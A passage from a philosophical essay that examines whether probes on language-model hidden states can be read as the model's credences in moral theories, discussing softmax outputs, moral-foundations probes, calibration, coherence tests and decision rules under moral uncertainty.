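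The researchers took the hidden state after the model had written the step, so the model had already processed every word the scorer would later read. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting what the text mentions. Researchers could check this by having the model read steps that a person wrote in defence of different theories. If the probe's output followed that text just as closely, there would be little reason to think it revealed the model's own view.

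The human checks also don't show that the points measure anything deeper, because even perfect agreement between people and the scorer would only confirm that both find the same considerations in the text. Three annotators divided points for a sample of steps, and their divisions had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scorer's. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they match. Lists of non-negative numbers with the same total tend to score well on this measure, so 0.859 is less impressive than it sounds. An annotator who gave every framework 20 points would have a similarity of 0.82 with the division 40/30/20/10/0, and 0.89 with 35/25/20/15/5.

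### Why the shares add up to one

The five outputs of this probe look like credences partly because softmax keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. If z_k is the projection for framework k, its share is

ŷ_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Projections of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give shares of about 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. Subtracting 5 from every projection gives the same shares, because softmax depends only on the differences between projections. A hidden state that pointed strongly away from all five frameworks could therefore produce the same output as one that pointed towards several of them.

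Credences have to add up to 1 only when exactly one of the possibilities must be true. This list doesn't meet that condition because it leaves out Ross's theory and rule utilitarianism, among others. Someone who accepted one of those might have almost no credence in any of the five, but the softmax probe would still give the five values that add up to 1. Adding a sixth option for "none of these" would help, but only if the training examples were correctly labeled with it.

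Some of the theories may also overlap. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian ethics and of Scanlon's contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. Someone he persuaded could coherently have a credence of 0.6 in each.

As a robustness check, Huang and colleagues scored the same reasoning on a second list of frameworks, without a fixed total. The list included consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes), deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. GPT-5's third steps received average scores of 76.2, 68.1, 58.7, 51.9 and 50.8, which add up to 305.7. This makes sense if each score measures how strongly a text draws on a framework, since a thorough paragraph can draw on several at once. Dividing by the total would change the 76.2 to 0.25, but the result would still describe the paragraph and would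 not be a credence.

### Moral foundations

Other researchers have built probes around Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that human moral judgement draws on several basic concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions of the theory add liberty.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, one for each moral foundation, on small open models. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and the other neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at its best layer. The test sets were tiny, however, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

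The six probes had related but distinct directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained the same way to detect non-moral features such as tense and sentiment. This suggests that the moral probes share a component, perhaps a general signal that a text raises a moral issue. But moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment doesn't rule out emotion as the explanation for the similarity.

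A similar method worked for dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The dilemma probes separated such sentences from neutral ones with an average accuracy of 94.2 per cent. But the labels did not record whether the nurse did the right thing, so a probe could succeed even if the model's activations encoded no judgement on that question.

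Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five moral foundations in 14 models. They computed a direction for each foundation by averaging the hidden states for about 200 scenarios that involve it and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. If the contrasting scenarios involve other foundations, the direction for care separates care from concerns such as loyalty. If they describe breaches of convention, the direction may also pick up what makes an issue moral.

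Yu and colleagues then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation onto these directions. In all seven models without instruction training, and for all five foundations, posts about the relevant foundation tended to have higher projections at the best layer than comparison posts. The separation was often modest. In the weakest reported case, a relevant post ranked above a comparison post slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Still, this is better evidence that the directions capture general content than accuracy on a benchmark's own templates, because the posts were not used to construct the directions.

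A foundation is still not a moral theory. Care, for example, is a kind of concern and cannot be true or false. The nearest proposition is perhaps that care matters morally, which utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Ross all accept. Reblitz-Richardson uses "framework" as a synonym for "foundation" and explains in a footnote that it does not refer to positions such as deontology or utilitarianism. A convinced utilitarian could feel the pull of sanctity every day and still think that it does not matter in itself. If a foundation probe measures any part of a moral outlook, the most likely candidate is how prominent a concern is, or how much weight it has.

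### Certitude, importance and robustness

Even if researchers replaced these labels with ones that recorded moral judgements, a graded output could measure several different things. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith distinguishes three ways such judgements vary. Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgement, importance is how much she thinks the matter counts, and robustness is how stable her confidence would be given new information and further reflection.

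How confident someone is that an act is wrong, how serious they think the wrong is, and how stable their confidence is can easily vary independently. A woman may be almost certain that it is wrong to read her flatmate's postcards, yet think that it hardly matters. She may also have a credence of only 0.2 that eating meat is wrong, yet believe that it would be a grave wrong if it were wrong at all. Two people may both be 70 per cent confident in act utilitarianism, one after a single lecture and the other after twenty years of study, but a clever objection would probably change the first person's confidence much more.

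Smith used the distinction between certitude, importance and robustness against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. Desires vary in strength and in stability. If stability corresponds to robustness, only strength is left to account for both certitude and importance, and it cannot vary in two ways at once. Projection onto a single probe direction has a similar problem. It gives one number per text, so it cannot separately measure how confident a model is, how important it judges the issue to be and how easily its judgement would change.

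A credence is a degree of certainty, and typical training data do little to separate certainty about a moral verdict from the seriousness of the matter or the difficulty of changing someone's mind about it. The commonsense subset of ETHICS includes the sentence "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", labeled "unacceptable". Most people would be sure of that verdict, consider the matter serious and be hard to talk out of it. If the other clear-cut examples are like this, a probe could predict the labels from a representation of any of the three features. An output of 0.95 might then reflect the gravity of the act, in which case a trivial but equally certain wrong would get a lower number.

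Graded labels would fix this only if the people who supplied them had graded their confidence. People asked "How wrong is this?" tend to rate importance, whereas people asked "How sure are you that this is wrong?" rate their confidence. The 100-point divisions in Huang and colleagues' study measure neither, since a consideration can take up most of a paragraph without anyone being confident about it or thinking it important.

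### From verdicts on cases to claims about theories

Even a probe that measured certitude about particular acts would not directly measure credence in a theory. For a person whose verdicts come entirely from moral theories, the two are related by

c(V) = Σ_T c(T) · c(V | T),

where c(V) is her credence in a verdict V, c(T) is her credence in theory T, and c(V | T) is how likely she thinks the verdict is if T is true. The sum runs over all the theories she considers possible.

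In Ross's case of the accident victims, act utilitarianism and Ross's theory both favour breaking a promise in order to help the victims, while a strict Kantian view forbids breaking it. A credence of 0.70 that breaking the promise is right could come from credences of 0.70 in utilitarianism and 0.30 in the Kantian view, or from 0.10 in utilitarianism, 0.60 in Ross's theory and 0.30 in the Kantian view. The probe's number alone wouldn't distinguish someone fairly confident of utilitarianism from someone who thinks it is probably false.

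A second case can distinguish the two sets of credences. If breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it, utilitarianism still favours breaking it, but Ross would keep it. The first set now gives 0.70 for breaking the promise and the second gives 0.10. With enough such cases, a researcher could in principle infer credences in theories from credences in verdicts. The ETHICS items are poorly suited to this because the theories usually give the same verdict on them. The method also assumes that verdicts come from theories, but many people are surer of particular verdicts than of the theories, and use those verdicts to judge the theories.

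A more direct approach would train a truth probe on settled subjects and apply it to the sentence "Act utilitarianism is true". Unlike the outputs in the four studies above, this probe's output would at least concern the right proposition. However, the approach would still face the problems of missing labels and wide acceptance, and it would require new checks.

One check is to replace the theory's name with its content. The probe should give about the same value to "Act utilitarianism is true" and "An act is right if and only if no available act would produce more welfare", since anyone who understands the name knows that the two are equivalent. A large difference would suggest that the probe responds to the word "utilitarianism" or to the words that usually appear with it. Given the paraphrase results for the ETHICS probes, we can't assume that a probe will pass this check.

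It is harder to tell whose belief the probe detects. People who write that utilitarianism is true usually believe it, and their later sentences tend to fit that belief. Keeping track of what an author or character thinks therefore helps a model predict text, whether or not it has a view of its own. A high output for "Act utilitarianism is true" might mean only that the model represents the writer as a utilitarian.

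Non-moral examples could help to separate these possibilities, because researchers know both the facts and the speaker's opinion. When Ptolemy explains that the Sun circles the Earth, for example, he believes a false claim. Training on many such passages, labelled by truth, would penalise a probe that only tracked the speaker's opinion. Researchers could then test the probe on the same sentence about utilitarianism in an essay by Bentham, in a Kantian's summary of the opposing view and in a neutral list of philosophical claims.

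If a probe for utilitarianism gave a high output on passages about Bentham and a low one on passages about Kant, it would most likely have detected a belief that the model attributes to someone in the text. A steady output across the passages would better support interpreting it as the model's credence, although some movement is compatible with credence, since a careful philosopher's acceptance of a theory may be modest evidence for it. A model trained to hold conversations also has to keep the assistant's opinions consistent, and these passages would not show whether a steady output reflected the model's own credence or that of the assistant character.

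## Whether probe outputs behave as probabilities

Even if a probe did read a state about whether act utilitarianism is true, its output of 0.70 would be a credence of 0.70 only if it were on the right scale. That scale depends heavily on how the researcher trains the probe. Routine choices about how many positive examples to use and how strongly to penalise large weights can each change the output substantially, even though the model being probed stays the same.

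### Base rates and regularisation

A logistic probe's projection estimates the log-odds of the label, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the promise case this is ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds are the sum of two terms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(f₁(h) / f₀(h)) + ln(π / (1 − π)).

Here f₁(h) and f₀(h) measure how common hidden states like h are among positive and negative training examples, respectively, and π is the share of examples that are positive. If half are positive, the second term is zero and the 0.85 comes entirely from the hidden state.

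Now suppose the researcher had used the same kinds of passages but only 10 per cent of them had the label "utilitarian". The second term becomes ln(1/9), or about −2.20. The projection falls from 0.85 to −1.35, and the probe probability falls from 0.70 to 0.21. π is the proportion of utilitarian passages in the dataset. It should not be treated as a prior, the credence someone has before considering the evidence, because nobody's prior credence in utilitarianism should depend on how many passages a researcher collected.

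Researchers sometimes remove the effect of the base rate on purpose. Xu and colleagues used balanced class weighting, which gives the positive and negative examples equal total weight. In the sample that Huang and colleagues drew from the virtue subset, the trait applied in about 12 per cent of items. If the virtue probe's training set had the same mix, an output of 0.70 from the balanced probe would correspond to about 0.24 from an unweighted one. Both outputs can be correct, because the first assumes that the trait applies in half of all items and the second that it applies in 12 per cent.

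Changing the penalty on large weights, by contrast, stretches or shrinks the projection. If a weaker penalty doubled the projection in the promise case from 0.85 to 1.70, the probe probability would rise from 0.70 to about 0.85. This would reverse the verdict on the promise, which changes when the credence in utilitarianism passes 5/6, or about 0.83. Xu and colleagues chose a penalty a hundred times stronger than the usual default, which is a reasonable precaution against overfitting but is unrelated to how confident a model is.

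If one passage has a higher projection than another, it still does after a researcher adds a constant to both or doubles both. The claim that a probe responds more strongly to one passage than to another is therefore much safer than any claim about the value of either projection.

### What a calibrated probe measures

The usual remedy for an arbitrary scale is calibration. A probe has good label calibration if, among the texts to which it gives about 0.70, about 70 per cent have the label. Researchers often measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average output and the share of positive labels, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

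ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share of positives in b − average output in b|.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.70 for each of 100 texts, of which 55 have the label, and 0.90 for each of another 100, of which 80 have it. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and their average, the expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.125. A variant that suits classifiers compares the probe's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is correct.

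After training, a researcher can reduce the error by replacing σ(z) with σ(az + c), where z is the projection, and choosing a and c to fit a separate set of labelled texts. The multiplier a can undo the effect of the penalty, and the constant c can undo that of the base rate. But the result depends on the new texts: the 0.21 from the unbalanced probe goes back up to 0.70 if half of them are positive, and the 0.70 from the balanced probe goes down to 0.21 if a tenth are. Rescaling makes the number agree with the labels in whichever set the researcher chose, without changing the model.

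A probe can be perfectly calibrated against truth labels without measuring how confident the model is. If 100 factual claims all produce the same projection and 70 of them are true, a calibrated probe assigns each claim a probability of 0.70. The model could still have credence 1 in each true claim and 0 in the others, encoded in a direction the probe does not measure.

The opposite case is a bigger problem for reading credences from a truth probe. Suppose an underconfident model has a credence of 0.60 in every true claim and 0.40 in every false one. A probe that reads exactly this state can separate the true claims from the false ones perfectly, so after calibration it assigns almost 1 to the true claims and almost 0 to the false ones. The probe has found the right state, but calibration has replaced the model's credences with more accurate ones. In general, calibrating a probe on truth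 corrects the model's errors of confidence if they are regular enough.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes a similar problem for the probabilities that language models give to words, and distinguishes the source distribution, from which the training data came, from the target distribution that someone wants to know. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model trained to imitate text will give "heads" a probability that reflects how often people write it. A model trained to predict the outcome correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because always guessing heads is the most accurate policy. Neither probability need match the coin's actual chance of 0.60. Data from the source distribution can still help with the target if we know how the two are related. For a moral probe, the source is the distribution of labels and the target is the model's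 credence, but the relationship between them is in dispute.

Some probes are trained on labels that describe the model's own behaviour. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models each factual question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the proportion of correct answers. They then interfered with the models' processing, for instance by blanking out the words that named the subject of a question and restoring hidden states at one place after another. Across eight models, the interventions that changed accuracy largely also changed the probe's output. This is decent evidence that the output depends on the same processing that produces the answers.

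The frequency of correct answers can differ from the model's confidence. When Teplica and colleagues asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A probe with perfect label calibration should give such a question a value near 0, regardless of the model's confidence. The method also requires a list of correct answers, which no one has for moral theories.

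### Calibration across moral frameworks

The ETHICS probes stayed highly confident when they failed on one another's subsets, and Xu and colleagues report very large calibration errors, above 0.4. For comparison, a probe that averaged 95 per cent confidence and classified 51 per cent of the items correctly would have an error of at least 0.44. Confidence was also a poor guide to which probe to trust, since letting the most confident probe decide each item gave worse results than averaging the probes. The pattern persisted from the smallest model to the largest, including in Llama-3.3-70B, which had the best accuracy overall.

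Xu and colleagues attribute the probe's overconfidence about ethics to how it decodes unfamiliar hidden states. They caution that this error does not necessarily show that the language model misrepresents its own uncertainty.

The utilitarianism probe was trained to predict whether option A was the more pleasant scenario, but the labels in the justice subset record whether some treatment was fair. A large error across subsets therefore may not mean that the probe's outputs are overconfident, because the researchers may only have compared the answer to one question with the labels for another.

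The result still matters for interpreting 0.70, because a probe can give extreme outputs on a text unlike any it has seen, and we can't tell from the number that the text is unfamiliar. The promise case resembles some ETHICS scenarios, but a philosophical argument about utilitarianism hardly resembles any of them. Even if the probe were well calibrated on the benchmark, we would therefore know little about what 0.70 means for either.

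### What could stand in for the missing labels

To calibrate a probe's outputs as credences in moral theories, or to test their accuracy, researchers would need to know which theories are true, and there is no agreement on this. Even if they knew, calibration would be difficult because it concerns frequencies across many claims, and there are only a few serious moral theories. If exactly one of ten theories were true, a probe that gave each of them 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, but its outputs would not favor any theory over the others. To test an output of 0.70, researchers would need many other claims that received about 0.70, most of which would have to come from outside moral theory.

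Annotators' opinions are the most obvious substitute. ChaosNLI, a dataset that Li, He and Li use in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), records 100 human judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose researchers collected 100 judgements on whether act utilitarianism is true, along with similar judgements on other claims, and rescaled a probe to fit them. An output of 0.70 for act utilitarianism would then estimate that 70 of the 100 people would say it is true. All 70 might be certain that it is true and the other 30 certain that it is false, so the number need not match anyone's credence. The scale would also depend on which philosophy department the researchers surveyed.

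Averaging annotators' credences would at least produce labels that are themselves credences, but a probe rescaled to fit them would estimate how confident a typical annotator is. If training on better arguments had given the model lower credences than the annotators have, the rescaling would hide the difference.

If the probe were calibrated against benchmark verdicts instead, an output of 0.70 would mean that annotators had approved of the act in 70 per cent of similar scenarios. Since utilitarians and Kantians agree about most everyday scenarios, the same output would be consistent with a model being certain of either theory. Each of these substitutes can give a probe an orderly scale, but none of them measures the model's credence in a theory.

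### Checks that need no labels

Calibration also doesn't guarantee coherence. As Li and colleagues point out, a well-calibrated system can give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, because calibration is averaged over many cases, usually with questions of one form. Unlike calibration, coherence can be checked without labels.

Li and colleagues built a set of checks for questions where exactly one of three labels applies. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three applied. If all the answers come from one probability distribution, the probabilities of "it is X" and "it is not X" add up to 1, the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, and "it is not X" has the same probability as "it is either Y or Z".

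Li and colleagues tested a commercial model called Jev, which its developer trained to return probabilities, and an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 160 items about textual inference and medical research. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the average error was 0.293, and in 196 of the 480 pairs both the statement and its negation received a probability below 0.5. When Qwen stated its probabilities in writing, the average error was 0.122. They also asked Jev every question twice to measure random variation, and found that its violations were about five times what that variation would produce.

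These numbers come from the models' answers, not from probes, but the checks can also identify the two scale problems in a probe. Suppose a model has credences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in theories A, B and C, and a probe reads them correctly except that it either shifts the log-odds by a constant or doubles them.

| Distortion | A | B | C | Total for A, B and C | B plus its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
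| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Log-odds shifted by ln(1/9) | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.172 | 0.251 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.500 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.714 | 1.000 |

The negation check detects the shift but not the doubling, because doubling the log-odds moves the probabilities of a claim and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves their sum unchanged. The total for the three theories detects both distortions. So a researcher who tests only negations cannot tell whether the penalty in training stretched the scale.

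In principle, the checks could also correct the scale. If halving the log-odds made the total come to 1 for these three theories, that alone would prove little, since a researcher can often find some multiplier that fits one set of rivals. But if the same multiplier worked for dozens of unrelated sets, we could reasonably conclude that the probe had been measuring coherent credences on a stretched scale. Smolin and Wilder similarly find that less capable models' answers to different kinds of question can sometimes be interpreted as measurements of one underlying variable on mismatched numerical scales. For example, a model might give an event a probability of 60 per cent and yet turn down a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

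Incoherence does not show that a model has no credences. When people judge three or more exhaustive possibilities, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Jev's did too, with an average total of 1.14. Coherence is a standard for credences, but both people and models can have credences that do not meet it. However, there is less reason to call the numbers probabilities as the violations become larger and less regular.

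### Conditional beliefs in twelve models

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested the coherence of probe outputs directly. The study used 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings. The probes gave each statement three probabilities, for True, False and Neither. The Neither statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The probes' raw scores were not probabilities, so the researchers rescaled them using a separate portion of the data, about a fifth of the total.

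They then joined pairs of statements in the form "Given x, P" and trained a second probe on these conditionals. To label them, they used a rule from three-valued logic. If x is true or neither, the conditional has the same value as P. If x is false, the conditional is neither. Writing T, F and N for the three probabilities, coherence requires four things:

1. T(P given x) ≤ T(P), because the conditional is true only when P is.
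2. F(P given x) ≤ F(P), because the conditional is false only when P is.
3. F(x) ≤ N(P given x), because a false x always makes the conditional neither.
4. N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x), because nothing else makes it neither unless P is.

Dies and colleagues prove that a single probability distribution over the values of x and P can produce all the numbers if and only if these four conditions hold. Almost no pairs met all four, and the highest rate for any model and subject was 0.21 per cent. But the violations were typically small. For each pair, the researchers calculated the smallest root-mean-square change that would make its nine probabilities coherent. The median across models was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

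The second and fourth conditions failed most often because the researchers chose for P only statements that the probe classified as true. F(P) was therefore usually tiny, and even small discrepancies could violate these conditions. For example, if "Oslo is in Norway" has a 0.01 probability of being false, a conditional about Oslo with a 0.02 probability of being false violates the second condition. But this concentration near certainty also makes small distances easier to achieve because, as Li and colleagues note, a system whose answers are all close to 0 or 1 has little room to be incoherent. A model divided between moral theories would not have this advantage, since its probabilities would be less extreme.

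Dies and colleagues used the conditional probabilities to measure how stable a belief is. If a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. For a belief P, they took every statement x that the probe did not classify as false and calculated the share for which "Given x, P" kept enough support to count as believed. In the median model, this graded belief stability averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. The probability of P on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

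To test whether stability was related to behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true and then challenged its answer three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." On average, the probability of the model's first answer changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. The measure counts changes in either direction, including when a belief grew stronger under challenge.

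If the association is real, a single probe probability leaves out a property, much like Smith's robustness, that affects how a model responds to pressure. The pattern of a probe's outputs across many conditionals might capture that property.

The ranking of the stability scores is more dependable than their exact values. Dies and colleagues tried a second method, which estimates the probability of each combination of values for x and P and calculates the conditional probability from those estimates. This pushed most of the scores up towards 1, but the two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. The second method also gave different probabilities for "x and P" and "P and x", whereas coherent credences would be the same for both.

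### Whether the labels produce the coherence

Near-coherent probe outputs might reflect near-coherent beliefs in the model, or they might only reflect the coherence of the researchers' labels. The labels are perfectly coherent because they come from a truth table, and a negated statement always gets the opposite label from the original. A probe that correctly predicted every label with certainty would therefore meet all four conditions exactly, even if the model had no coherent beliefs and just stored enough geography for a classifier to recover the labels.

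Two of the findings fit this explanation. Cities, the most clear-cut of the three subjects, had the smallest distances from coherence, as we would expect if accurate probes get their coherence from their labels. And the distances generally grew when Dies and colleagues replaced their main probe with one that compares the average hidden state in each class with the average in the others. The models were the same, so at least part of the coherence must come from the probe.

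But the labels do not guarantee this result. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals separately from the one for single statements, and they kept the cities, drugs and words in the test set out of the training set. The two probes could easily have made errors that were inconsistent with each other. Their outputs were mostly consistent, which shows that the hidden states carry fairly consistent information about truth across single statements and conditionals. Dies and colleagues describe the outputs as estimates of epistemic support and decline to identify them with a unique hidden credence.

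A stronger test would train the probe only on simple affirmative statements, then check whether its outputs for negations, disjunctions and conditionals follow the rules of probability. This test is demanding, since some earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences. Other researchers use consistency between a claim and its negation as the training objective. Passing the negation check is not evidence for those probes, because they were trained to pass it.

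Another useful control would be to train on labels from a different truth table, such as one in which a conditional is neither true nor false whenever x is neither. If a probe learned this rule just as well and its outputs became coherent by the new standard, the coherence would come from the labels. If its outputs did not become coherent by that standard, that would be some evidence that the model has a structure of its own.

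### A coherence test for moral theories

Dies and colleagues tested three factual subjects with known answers. For moral theories, the best design would start with a probe trained on settled non-moral facts, so that any coherence in its outputs could not come from moral labels. Researchers would then apply the probe to claims about act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, Ross's theory and the possibility that none of the three is true.

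The researchers should test negations first. A probe might just learn to reverse its output at the word "not", so they should test both "act utilitarianism is not true" and a description of the same possibility that avoids the word, as Li and colleagues did. The second could say that Kant's theory, Ross's theory or some other alternative to act utilitarianism is true. The probe should give both descriptions the same value.

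The outputs for the four possibilities should add up to 1. This needs a separate check because testing claims two at a time, as Dies and colleagues did, is not enough. If a probe gave 0.50 to each of the three named theories, any two would total 1, which is consistent with their being mutually exclusive, but all three would total 1.50.

Conditioning on an argument would be the most informative check and the hardest to design. Let x be the claim that every well-known objection to utilitarianism fails. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.50 in x, a credence of 0.90 in utilitarianism given x, and a credence of 0.50 in utilitarianism given that x is false. Its overall credence should then be

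0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.70.

A probe that gave 0.90 and 0.50 for the two conditionals but 0.40 for utilitarianism on its own would be incoherent.

The main measure that Dies and colleagues used would need a change to work here. Their first condition means that "Given x, P" can never be more probably true than P alone, so a good argument could never raise the number. In the example, the conditional would be true with probability 0.45, false with probability 0.05 and neither with probability 0.50. The ordinary conditional credence is the probability that the conditional is true divided by the probability that it is either true or false, which is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Their second method includes this division.

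The Neither class is another difficulty, because the probes in that study learned it from made-up names. A high value for Neither may therefore indicate little more than unfamiliar words. "Utilitarianism" is a familiar word, and a model that suspends judgement about it might be in a very different state from one that has never encountered the name "Norminsk". The researchers would need other examples of suspended judgement, perhaps from open questions in history or mathematics.

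Researchers would also need to know how large a violation is too large. Li and colleagues compared each violation with the variation between repeated answers, but repeating a prompt gives a probe almost exactly the same hidden state each time. A better comparison for probes would be the variation between different wordings of the same claim. If readings for "act utilitarianism is true" ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across paraphrases, a total of 1.10 for the claim and its negation could be explained by wording alone, but a single reading of 0.70 would also be too dependent on wording to treat as a precise credence.

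Finally, the researchers could present the argument itself and see whether the output moved to its earlier conditional value. A coherent reasoner who becomes convinced of x should move from 0.70 to 0.90. This test would help distinguish credences from the stored share of philosophers who hold each view, since reading an argument gives a model no reason to revise its estimate of how many philosophers are utilitarians.

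### Whether moral credences must obey the probability laws

These tests assume that credences in moral theories should obey the laws of probability, as probabilism holds for credences in general. One standard argument for probabilism is that someone whose credences break these laws could have had more accurate ones whatever the truth is. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.70 in utilitarianism and 0.60 in its negation. Her total Brier penalty is 0.45 if utilitarianism is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have reduced those penalties to about 0.41 and 0.61. The other standard argument is that her credences would lead her to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

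Both arguments look less secure if expressivists are right about ethics. Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan for what to do, and does not primarily represent a fact. How much someone likes tea and how much she likes coffee need not add up to any particular total, so it is unclear why the strengths of her attitudes for and against utilitarianism should add up to 1. In *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that expressivists need to find a graded attitude that can represent moral uncertainty, and then do the harder task of explaining why it should meet requirements like those on credence.

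An expressivist could try to keep the accuracy argument by adopting a modest notion of truth, on which calling utilitarianism true is just another way of endorsing it. The penalties in the example then make sense, but it is less clear why anyone should want to minimise them. We want beliefs about the weather to be accurate because they are supposed to fit the weather, and there may be no reason to hold an attitude with a different function to the same standard.

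A second reply uses claims that mix facts and morals, such as "either the friend has already moved house or breaking the promise is wrong". Anyone can have a credence in the first half, and it would be strange to be less confident in the whole claim than in that half. If the laws of probability govern the factual part and other rules govern the moral part, it is hard to see what could govern the combination. This seems to me a strong reason for using a single set of rules, although it does not explain why they should be the rules of probability.

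The argument from guaranteed losses can also work without bets on which theory is true. Suppose a woman takes only utilitarianism and Kantian deontology seriously, with credences of 0.70 and 0.60, and her credence in a theory sets how much she will sacrifice for something valuable only on that theory. She will give up 0.65 units of something valuable on both theories to gain 1 unit by utilitarian standards, and another 0.55 to gain 1 unit by Kantian standards. She has then given up 1.20 units and gained only 1, whichever theory is true. On either theory, she would have done better to do nothing, and no event had to settle which theory was right.

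This version is relevant to expressivists because it is about plans and sacrifices, but it assumes that the theories share a scale and that the strength of a moral attitude determines how much to sacrifice for it. Both assumptions are contestable. An expressivist who rejects either one can accept that a model has moral attitudes, and even that a probe ranks their strength correctly, while denying that there is any fact about whether the right number is 0.70 or 0.85.

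## Calibrating a probe against what the model chooses

Researchers have no list of true moral theories to compare a probe's output with, but they can compare it with the model's own choices. A probe has good behavioural calibration if its probabilities agree with those choices, given some rule that links credence to choice. The rule is needed because few agents who are uncertain about morality would simply match the frequency of their choices to their credences, for example by doing what utilitarianism favours about 70 per cent of the time when they have a credence of 0.70 in act utilitarianism.

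### Rules that link credence to choice

In the promise case, the woman had a credence of 0.70 in act utilitarianism, which favoured breaking the promise by 1 unit, and 0.30 in Kantian deontology, which favoured keeping it by 5 units. If she faced this choice many times, how often she broke the promise would depend on her decision rule.

| Rule | How often she breaks the promise |
|---|---|
| Follow the more credible theory | Always |
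| Follow each theory as often as her credence in it | 70% of the time |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Never |
| Favour higher expected choiceworthiness, with some randomness | 31% of the time |
| Choose the act whose worst evaluation is least bad | Never, whatever her credences |

The 31 per cent is σ(−0.80), from a standard model of noisy choice. If the two theories had equal amounts at stake, the woman who maximises expected choiceworthiness would always break the promise, and her credence would still be 0.70.

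The literature on moral uncertainty separates credences in moral theories from the rule for acting on them. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a "metanormative theory" as a function that takes a set of moral theories, the credences in them and their evaluations of the acts, and returns an ordering of the acts. A language model could in principle use any such function. One prompt in *MET* (2026) gives a model several to choose from, including committing to one framework, choosing the most probable answer and maximising expected value.

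An observer who knew the woman's rule could infer her credence by varying the stakes and finding where her choice changes. Suppose breaking the promise gains g units under utilitarianism and loses l under the Kantian view. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness and her credence in utilitarianism is c, she breaks the promise when c · g > (1 − c) · l, so she switches to keeping it when l/g rises above c/(1 − c). For a credence of 0.70, that happens at 7/3, or about 2.3. The observer would learn very little from how often she breaks the promise at fixed stakes.

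We may not need to know the exact rule. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, look for conditions that any roughly rational agent would meet. Their agent picks the choice probabilities q that maximise

Σ_a q_a · EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of act a and C is a strictly convex function that allows for randomness. One version of C gives the noisy rule in the table. Another gives an agent that balances expected utility against staying close to a default policy, much as developers' training methods often do. The utilities can depend on the act and on the true state of the world, but not on the particular case. Without that restriction, an observer could explain any behaviour at all by inventing a new preference for every case.

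Two conditions follow, whatever the utilities are. First, the belief must summarise everything the agent knows about the state that affects its choice. If a model gives each patient in a group a 20 per cent chance of a disease, and those it decides to treat are ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Second, as the belief rises, choices must shift towards acts that are relatively better if the belief is true. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, across four medical settings. The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, though not much in the strongest models.

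The method works with any way of measuring beliefs, so a probe's output could replace the stated probability, though Yamin and colleagues are wary of using probes this way because the training labels bring in outside information. For moral theories, however, we can test only the second condition. Testing the first requires the true diagnosis, and nobody can supply the equivalent for utilitarianism.

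### One number behind sixteen answers

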